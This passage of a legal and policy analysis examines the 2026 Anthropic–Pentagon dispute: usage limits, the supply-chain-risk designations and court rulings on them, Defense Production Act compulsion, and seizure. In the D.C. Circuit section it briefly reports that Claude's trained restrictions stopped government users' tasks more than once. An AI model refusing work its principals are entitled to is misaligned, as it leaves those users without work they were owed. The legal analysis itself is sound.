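OpenAI's technical control may protect its limits better than these clauses do. The company says it provides its models only through the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters and can check for itself whether anyone crosses its red lines. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not cover. The cloud-only limit excludes a drone that carries the model on board, but perhaps not one that receives its targets over a data link.

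OpenAI's control over the filters is also in tension with the permission for all lawful purposes. If a filter blocks a lawful military task, the published clauses do not settle whether OpenAI must remove the filter. In his June memorandum, Trump told national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. He also told them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, although agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum cannot change a signed contract, but an official who follows it would try to remove OpenAI's discretion over filters from the next one.

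### An example: location data bought from a broker

Suppose a Pentagon office, without a warrant, buys a year of phone-location records covering two million people in American cities. It asks a model to work out where each of them lives, works and worships, and whom they meet. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get long-term location records from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it buys.

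If "any lawful use" is the contract's only usage limit, the office needs a legal opinion that the purchase and the analysis are permitted. Government lawyers write that opinion, and the vendor has no contract term it can use to contest it.

Anthropic's wording forbids the project even if it is lawful. Searching through the lives of two million people would count as "mass" surveillance under any ordinary meaning of the word, though the two sides could argue over where "mass" begins.

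OpenAI's terms of February 28 would probably have allowed it. Their ban on "unconstrained monitoring" of "private information" applied only in line with existing legal authorities. The office could reply that openly sold information is not private and that its internal rules constrain the monitoring. *All Lawful Use* found nothing in the contract to stop the Pentagon from using ChatGPT for this.

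The March 2 amendment comes much closer to Anthropic's ban. It prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Tillipman sees two ways around it. The new clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the government could argue that the clause forbids only what the law already forbids. That reading is strained, because the mention of bought data would then add almost nothing where the purchase is legal. The clause's other weakness, the word "intentionally", is more serious. If the office said it was looking for foreign spies, and the model profiled thousands of Americans along the way, the office could call those profiles incidental. Anthropic's policy has a similar gap, because it permits foreign intelligence analysis and the office could describe the project as that.

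On these facts, the March amendment binds the Pentagon beyond existing law, at least while the agreement containing it is in force. OpenAI might also notice the breach if its filters flag the requests and its staff are free to act on what they see. Anthropic cannot see prompts on a classified network, so it would learn of a breach only if someone told it.

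## Exclusion from government supply: the Anthropic designations and the courts

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 2026, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that time.

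A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later called this a secondary boycott, meaning pressure on a company through its business partners.

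Agencies, including some with no military role, began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform for federal agencies, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model.

The formal paperwork came after Friday, February 27. On Monday, March 2, Under Secretary Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on the risks of Claude. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, relying on two statutes, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

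### The two statutes

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, comes from the defense authorization act for 2011. Congress passed it out of worry that the global production of computer equipment had left military networks open to attack. The statute applies where an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system, such as one used for intelligence, weapons or the command of troops. The secretary may then bar the supplier from providing equipment for such systems.

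Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell committees of Congress which alternatives he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not require the secretary to warn the supplier first. Judge Lin presumed this was because most hostile suppliers are foreign and have no right to due process under the US Constitution. A supplier can challenge the designation in an ordinary federal district court.

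The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. Any agency head can use it for the agency's own purchases, and it covers more than national security systems. According to the D.C. Circuit, it lets an agency refuse to contract with a supplier and bar the agency's contractors from using that supplier as a subcontractor on the agency's work. The agency head must make the same two findings, that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

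Section 4713 gives the supplier more procedural protection than the older statute, since it normally guarantees notice and a chance to respond before the decision. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency may delay both until after the decision. But the section defines the risk more broadly. It covers acts by "any person", and its list of those acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" where the older statute has "otherwise subvert". Only the D.C. Circuit can review a decision under § 4713, and the supplier has 60 days to petition it.

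Anthropic therefore had to sue twice over one dispute. It filed both cases on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

### What contractors may do with Claude

Hegseth's post went well beyond either statute. The government conceded in the California case that he had no statutory basis for banning "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and argued that he could not have meant it. But he never withdrew the post, and at a hearing in March a government lawyer would not agree to an order blocking that part of it. The government described the legal effect of the § 3252 designation as much narrower, saying it excluded Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor, from procurements involving national security systems.

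The table compares the orders on this narrower reading.

| Situation | February 27 posts (blocked) | § 3252 designation (set aside) | § 4713 designation (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor builds Claude into a military command system | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| A subcontractor supplies Claude for a Pentagon office system with no national security role | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| A contractor's programmers use Claude as a coding tool on a weapons contract | Banned | Allowed if the tool is incidental to the contract | Probably banned |
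| A defense contractor uses Claude for its payroll or its private customers | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| A civilian agency buys Claude | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |

The coding tool is the hardest case. The regulations under § 3252 exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract", so an AI coding assistant might be exempt unless the contract requires it or the work depends significantly on it. Under § 4713, a contractor could argue that a software subscription is not a subcontract. Relying on that argument would be risky, because the Pentagon told its offices to write the prohibition into all contracts with the defense industry. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, says the label blocks the use of Anthropic's models on defense contracts, and mentions no exception for tools.

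A contractor that uses Claude throughout its business may also find it hard to prove that none of its defense work involved Claude. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. If many drop them, the designation will have part of the effect of Hegseth's boycott, though its wording is different.

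### The California case

On March 26, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. It restored the status quo of February 27 while the case continued. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other vendors. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

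By the time of the injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave the reports little weight because the injunction was already protecting the company when they came out.

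Her final judgment of August 27 decided most of the case for Anthropic, on three main grounds.

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for protected speech. To establish retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive.

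Lin relied on the officials' own statements to determine their motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", "corporate virtue-signaling" and putting "Silicon Valley ideology" above American lives. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet Anthropic's usage limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised the company's work, and the private negotiations had stayed polite. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

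The government answered that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without commenting publicly. It noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years and was penalized only after it refused. This is a strong point because Anthropic announced its refusal and criticized the Pentagon's position in the same statement, so the timing alone cannot show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked the government.

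Lin rejected the argument by citing another passage in the filings, where the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing. That inference is disputable, because the Pentagon might have had no reason to suspect Anthropic of sabotage if the company had signed. The email is better evidence for her conclusion, since officials who really expected sabotage would probably not have been close to signing a contract with Anthropic.

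Courts give the government more latitude when it acts as a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that the government had gone beyond that role by telling private companies whom they could do business with. She added that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient test for the government as a customer, because a permanent, government-wide ban far exceeded what the supposed risk required. At the July hearing, she had asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

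**Lack of due process.** The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to hear a company before damaging its reputation and taking away a legal right. Anthropic had lost its right to be considered for federal work. Lin relied on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in a case involving Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have let Hesai respond before applying the label, because the Pentagon had shown no particular need for urgency.

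Lin saw no urgency in Anthropic's case either, since the Pentagon itself decides when to install a new Claude model. A hearing could also have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to disable a deployed model.

Section 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Lin wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of one, and his six identical letters to Congress omitted the subject. Michael, who was also the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. He said a reorganization had given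 his office the job, but did not say that anyone had amended the regulations.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority to tell agencies what to buy. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none at all. But she found that Treasury, State, Homeland Security and other agencies had acted unlawfully when they stopped using Claude on Trump's orders, and she refused to delay her permanent injunction by a week. The Pentagon could still choose another vendor in the usual way.

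### The Washington case

In the Washington case, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered Anthropic's petition, but agreed to hear the case quickly. Its four-page ruling weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the supply of vital AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

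At the argument on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Retired officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity backed briefs supporting Anthropic. The government had one outside brief, by a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

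On September 25, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Much of the decision depended on the word "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority took manipulating a product to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling it. It took "denying" a product's function to mean declining to allow it, and on this reading neither word implies bad intent.

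On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, and a refusal denies the Pentagon use of the product. The majority accepted that the company acted "with noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what a supplier does, regardless of its reasons. Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not change the outcome, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

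This reasoning avoids the technical mistake in Michael's memorandum because it does not depend on secret access to a deployed model. The majority also treated two incidents differently from Lin, noting that Claude's restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once, whereas Lin gave little weight to the refusals at the CDC.

In the other incident, the Anthropic executive asked a contractor a question. According to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the question was about the military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. The majority thought the question left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed, but Lin saw no sign of interference.

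The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments:

- **Alternatives:** Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every way in which contractors might use Claude.
- **Notice:** Even if the Pentagon should have warned Anthropic first, the error was harmless. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider.
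- **Due process:** The need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear the company after the decision.
- **Free speech:** The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, and its support for AI regulation was not the cause.

Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

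The statute's text gives each side some support. "Maliciously" modifies only one of the verbs, and Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 although the older law said "adversary". But if "manipulate" covers every kind of control over a product, the narrower verbs add almost nothing, and the statute would cover nearly all commercial AI. Under the majority's definition, OpenAI could also be a supply-chain risk because of its trained refusals and safety filters. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, but the majority accepted a brief finding on that point in Anthropic's case.

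Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth did not give the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

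Full courts rarely grant requests for rehearing, but this one may have a better chance than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive, and expects it to rehear this case. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20.

### Why the two courts disagreed

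The two rulings conflict partly because the statutes' definitions differ, and on this point both can be correct. A supplier that openly enforces its contract may "manipulate" a product in the majority's sense without being an "adversary" who would "subvert" a military system. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower "adversary" definition.

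The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because the First and Fifth Amendments mean the same thing under either statute. But the courts were judging different actions. Lin ruled on the whole campaign, including Trump's ban on use by civilian agencies and Hegseth's boycott, which the government agreed she should consider together. The posts contained the most open hostility to Anthropic's opinions, and the government could not defend the boycott. The D.C. Circuit had to decide whether Hegseth could lawfully exclude Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain. That exclusion is much closer to an ordinary customer's decision, and a contract dispute is a more natural explanation for it.

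The judges also differed over how much to trust the Pentagon. The D.C. majority said that national security assessments call for "more deference". Lin agreed that the government deserved deference but looked for evidence to support its fears, and found that the main fear was based on a misunderstanding of the technology.

The government's positions are hard to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion because Anthropic had refused a contract term. In California, the government said it feared secret changes to the model regardless of the contract's terms. If that fear was the real reason, accepting the term would not have removed it. The two positions are compatible only if the refusal made the Pentagon suspect sabotage, which is hard to believe given the months of courteous emails between Michael and Amodei.

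The majority's view of urgency is also open to challenge. The Pentagon said the product was too dangerous to discuss with Anthropic beforehand, but gave itself up to 180 days to remove it. It might have had good reason to block new purchases at once while replacing existing installations gradually, but it could probably have taken a week to hear from Anthropic first, as the Hesai ruling suggests it should have.

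The § 4713 designation remains in force for now. The Pentagon may refuse to buy from Anthropic and may bar its contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and its unrelated business with defense contractors. The government can ask higher courts to remove that protection.

### Government use after the ban

The government kept working with Anthropic while defending the designations in court. When Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay in March, it pointed out that the Pentagon was demanding Claude for its own use during the six-month transition while forbidding contractors to use it on defense work. A customer may need time to replace even a supplier it distrusts, so a transition period does not prove bad faith.

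The government's interest in Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, is harder to explain this way, because there was no old installation to replace. Judge Lin recounted that Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before offering the model to anyone outside the company. On April 7 it announced Project Glasswing, a program for using Mythos to defend computer systems. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. According to news reports from about that time, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the NSA had begun to deploy it.

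NASA is a civilian agency, and the injunction had lifted Trump's ban on its use of Anthropic's products. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and on April 8 the D.C. Circuit had left the § 4713 designation in place. The NSA's use was not necessarily illegal. Under the act, an agency "may" exclude a supplier after making the required findings, so the Pentagon can make exceptions. The designation also restricts procurement, which may not include this security work, because Anthropic said it had committed substantial resources to it at no cost to national security customers.

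Officials could argue that a model used to search for software flaws, with specialists checking the results, is less dangerous than one that troops depend on in combat. The government did not make this argument to Lin. If the argument is correct, the Pentagon could have limited the designation to combat systems, which is the kind of less intrusive measure that both statutes required Hegseth to consider.

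## Compulsion: priority orders, seizure and compensation

At the end of a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that if Anthropic rejected his terms, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and require it to provide Claude without restrictions. Three days later, he moved to exclude Anthropic from military supply. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended the meeting and described the threat. The government did not dispute her account of the meeting before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

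The Pentagon never carried out the threat, as Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reported on March 2, so no court has ruled on it. The February 27 posts contained a similar demand, that Anthropic keep serving the Pentagon during the six-month transition, but cited no law requiring this. Anthropic had already offered to help, so the government did not need such a law.

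### How a priority order works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that factories would fill military orders before civilian ones. President Biden later used its information-gathering title to make AI developers report on training, safety tests and model weights. Hegseth probably meant Title I, which lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them. The law professor Rozenshtein calls this the statute's core power of compulsion in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department for most industrial goods and services, and the department in turn lets the Pentagon place priority orders.

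Suppose the Navy wants a model to help plan ship repairs, and the developer is short of computing power. A Navy contracting officer sends a rated order, which carries a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the Defense Production Act applies. The usual rating is DO, and a few of the most urgent programs get DX. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over ordinary orders.

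The developer must accept the order unless it has a recognized ground for refusal. If it cannot otherwise meet the Navy's date, it has to make other customers wait. It may not charge the Navy more, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable ordinary order. It also has to pass the rating on to the suppliers it needs for the job, so a cloud company would have to put the Navy's work first too. The Act protects the developer from liability if a displaced customer sues over the delay.

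Under Commerce's regulations, a developer that cannot deliver by the Navy's date must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may also refuse if:

- the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform;
- it makes the item only for its own use and has sold none in the past two years.

Commerce can override these optional grounds and direct the company to accept.

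Title I separately lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the president thinks necessary. A priority order requires a company to fill one buyer's order first, whereas an allocation can reserve part of a company's capacity or limit what anyone may use a product for. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that the government has hardly used the power since. Commerce's regulations allow allocation only when supply is too short for priority orders to meet defense needs, or when such orders would severely disrupt the economy.

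Anyone who willfully disobeys an order under Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the risk of prison seriously. Rozenshtein therefore expects a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and ask a judge to block the order within days.

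### Expiry and proposed changes

Most of the Act's powers are temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved their expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The president signed the bill on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Unless Congress extends the powers again, agencies will not be able to issue new rated contracts after December 11. They could arguably still place rated orders under existing rated contracts, as the law firm Haynes Boone explained about an earlier lapse.

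A bill to renew the Act until 2031 would also narrow Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it has not become law. The limit would be modest, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. Still, the government would have to connect its order to a particular emergency, which would be hard in an ordinary contract dispute.

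The same committee voted along party lines to reject an amendment aimed at the Anthropic dispute. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, had proposed to forbid agencies from retaliating against vendors that limit risky technology to protect Americans. Warren Davidson, a Republican, called the amendment "out of place" in a traditionally bipartisan law and noted that Congress had not yet settled its approach to AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

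### The existing model, delivered first

The government would have a strong legal case if it ordered Claude as Anthropic sells it and asked only to be served first. Agencies regularly use priority ratings to buy software and computer services, and Rozenshtein considers this power well established. The Pentagon would seldom have to wait for the model itself, since the weights are easy to copy. But it would compete with other customers for computing power and for the engineers who prepare a new version for classified networks, and a rated order would help it get both.

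Anthropic could object to an order so large that it shut out most commercial users, because the government would then be controlling the market for the product. The Act allows such control only if the president finds that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious hardship to civilian buyers. A developer would also have a good objection to an order for a model that it uses only internally and has never sold, although Commerce could override that objection.

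None of this would have given Hegseth what he wanted in February, because the Pentagon already had Claude and a rated order on regular terms would have included the usage policy.

### The existing model without use limits

The government's best argument for removing the limits is that the product would stay the same, because the weights would not change. Judge Lin later called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit". Commerce could override the company's right to insist on its regular terms. Alternatively, the president could allocate Claude to the Pentagon and use the words "upon such conditions" to set the terms. Rozenshtein thinks that broad language arguably favors the government, though he agrees with the legal researcher Charlie Bullock that neither side's case is "a slam dunk".

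Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. But it had relaxed other usage rules for the military, so the policy looks more like a negotiable term than part of the product.

Anthropic has a better argument based on the meaning of "allocate". To allocate something is to divide it among the people who want it, and Commerce's regulations tie the power to shortages. The Pentagon had a working copy of Claude and lacked only permission for certain uses, which is not a shortage like that of aluminum in 1951.

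Anthropic could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to be clear when it gives the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. Shortly before Hegseth's threat, the Supreme Court had used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would answer that Congress plainly did authorize the president to direct industry, and that one license matters far less than a tariff on most imports. However, the principle behind such an order would let the president rewrite any supplier's license for the sake of national defense.

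The government would have had a reasonable chance of winning, but winning would have changed less than it seemed during the dispute. The Pentagon could have used Claude for the two forbidden purposes without breaching a contract, though Claude would still have refused whatever its training led it to refuse.

### A retrained model

To change those refusals, the government would have to order Anthropic to train a different model. It could point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have both interpreted the Act as allowing the government to make companies accept orders for products they do not normally make. Anthropic had also trained Claude Gov specially for classified work, so the government could argue that custom training is a service the company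 already performs.

The best-known recent use of the Defense Production Act to get a company to make a new product involved General Motors, which had never made ventilators before the pandemic. In March 2020 Trump ordered his health secretary to require the company to accept and prioritize ventilator contracts, and it built 30,000 ventilators. But General Motors had already begun preparing to make them with a specialist firm, so the case shows little about what would happen if a company refused.

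Anthropic has the better textual argument. The regulations let a supplier refuse an order for an item it does not supply, and a model trained to follow different principles fits that exception much better than the same model under a new license. Baker argues that if Congress had wanted to force companies to make unfamiliar products, it should have said so clearly, and the major questions doctrine supports him.

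Courts also hesitated when the FBI tried to compel Apple to help unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, in one case by writing new software. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Rozenshtein notes that the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, because Congress wrote that law to compel production.

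The First Amendment generally forbids the government from making people express views they reject. Anthropic could argue that writing principles for Claude and training the model to follow them are editorial choices, and that an order to train against those principles would force its staff to write what they oppose. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that idea extends.

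The government could answer that a model on a classified network is a tool, and that no officer who uses it would mistake its answers for Anthropic's opinions. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) the Supreme Court let Congress withhold funds from universities whose law schools excluded military recruiters, partly because hosting a recruiter does not imply agreement with the military's policies. That precedent is a serious obstacle for Anthropic, but it does not settle the question, because the law schools only had to admit recruiters, whereas Anthropic's employees would have to write the training material. A judge who found that the Act does not cover retraining would not need to decide the question.

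### An essential product from a distrusted maker

Hegseth presented the Act and the supply-chain-risk designation as alternatives. To use the Act, he would have had to treat Anthropic's technology as essential to the military, but the designation required him to find that the military must exclude it. Judge Lin and Rozenshtein both pointed out the contradiction, and Lin treated it as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

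The government could answer that a product can be essential even if its maker is unreliable. An army that depends on a single ammunition plant has more reason to worry about the owner's intentions, because it cannot easily buy elsewhere. On this view, compulsion and exclusion both address dependence on a supplier that reserves the right to refuse, either by taking away its choice or by removing it as a supplier.

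This answer works if the danger lies in Anthropic's open refusal to permit certain uses, which is how the D.C. Circuit later understood it. But Under Secretary Michael wrote in his memorandum that the government feared secret tampering. If so, the answer fails, because nobody who suspected a company of poisoning its models would order it to train another one. Hegseth also weakened the claim that Claude was essential when he told Amodei at the same meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors. That remark might not have stopped him from using the Act, since Title I lets the president act on what he "deems necessary or appropriate", and courts rarely question such judgments.

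### Seizure after *Youngstown*

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had acted unlawfully. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

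Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. In 1947, Congress had rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes, so Truman's power was at its weakest.

In 1952 the Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using that power. Congress let the power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who took a developer's weights on his own authority would therefore be claiming a power that Congress once granted and then let lapse.

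The government retains some power to seize under other laws. A provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president place compulsory orders for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill them. The provision covers "articles or materials", a phrase that fits artillery shells better than a license for a general-purpose model.

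### Compensation and the aircraft patent pool

The government must pay even for a lawful seizure, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually award what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. Model weights probably qualify as property, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can. Their price would be hard to determine, because developers do not normally sell the weights of their best models outright. A developer might lose only a license fee if the copy stayed on a military network, but it could lose much of the value of its business if the government gave the copy to a competitor.

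Temporary control can also be expensive for the government. The Army took over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim compensation for the customers it lost as well as for the use of its building and machines. Other companies may not be compensated for their losses. In October 1917 the government requisitioned all the steel plate that one company would produce in 1918, and in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) a customer with a valuable contract for some of that plate got nothing. Businesses that lost access to a model because the military needed the capacity could also get nothing.

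Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the US government can use a patented invention without seizing the patent or getting the owner's permission, and so can contractors working for it with its authorization. The owner cannot stop them and can only sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation". The statute has a similar rule for copyright, under which Bitmanagement won its award against the Navy. But it does not oblige anyone to hand over a secret file. It could help the Pentagon use a copy of Claude it already holds, but not obtain a model that has never left Anthropic's servers.

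The government has also used the prospect of a forced purchase to get companies to reach an agreement. Before the United States entered the First World War, the companies that held the Wright and Curtiss patents were in conflict over the basic methods of controlling an airplane, and other manufacturers feared being sued. In March 1917 Congress set aside $1 million to buy or condemn the key patents. Under pressure from the Army and Navy, the manufacturers instead formed an association that summer and licensed their patents to one another. Members paid $200 for each airplane they built. Wright-Martin received $135 of this and Curtiss $40, until each had received $2 million. The remaining $25 funded the association.

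Hegseth's threat might have worked the same way. Baker observes that the mere availability of a power can be enough to get results through consultation, and Rozenshtein suggests that the legal uncertainty may have been intentional. But the aircraft companies were arguing about money, and a fixed royalty could settle that dispute. Anthropic objected to particular uses of its product, and no payment from the Pentagon would have resolved that objection.

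The pool also shows how little a license provides by itself. It ended the threat of lawsuits, but American manufacturers still lacked experience with modern combat aircraft, and American pilots in France flew mainly French and British designs. A patent at least describes the invention publicly, whereas AI developers keep many of their methods secret, and some of that knowledge is only in their employees' heads.

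### Willing engineers and continued research

An order under the Act binds a company, but its employees can resign. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. The government may draft people into the armed forces, but the Act gives it no power to draft a developer's researchers. Anthropic told the court that giving up its usage limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Some of its employees presumably joined for that purpose and might leave, and competitors would be glad to hire them. Others might stay for the pay, or because a war had changed their minds.

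Reluctant engineers are a particular problem for a retraining order. A judge can easily check whether a company has delivered a file, and testers can measure how often the new model refuses requests, but it is much harder to tell whether the people who trained it did their best work. A team could choose mediocre training data or miss a subtle fault, and an outside expert might not be able to distinguish reluctance from an honest mistake.

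The government could avoid this by taking the weights and paying a more willing contractor to retrain them. It would then own a copy of one model, which would soon be out of date. To get the developer's next model, it would need the company to keep raising money and running experiments. Title I lets the government claim priority for work a company can already do, but investors decide whether to fund research that may fail. They would have less reason to fund it if they expected the government to take the successful results at a price set by a court.

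## Secrecy: restricted nuclear data, cryptography research and publication

A government that cannot make researchers work for it may still be able to stop them from publishing. Under the US executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produced for it. A company that designs a better radar at its own expense may therefore publish the design, subject to export rules. Congress has made exceptions for nuclear technology and patent applications.

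### Restricted data

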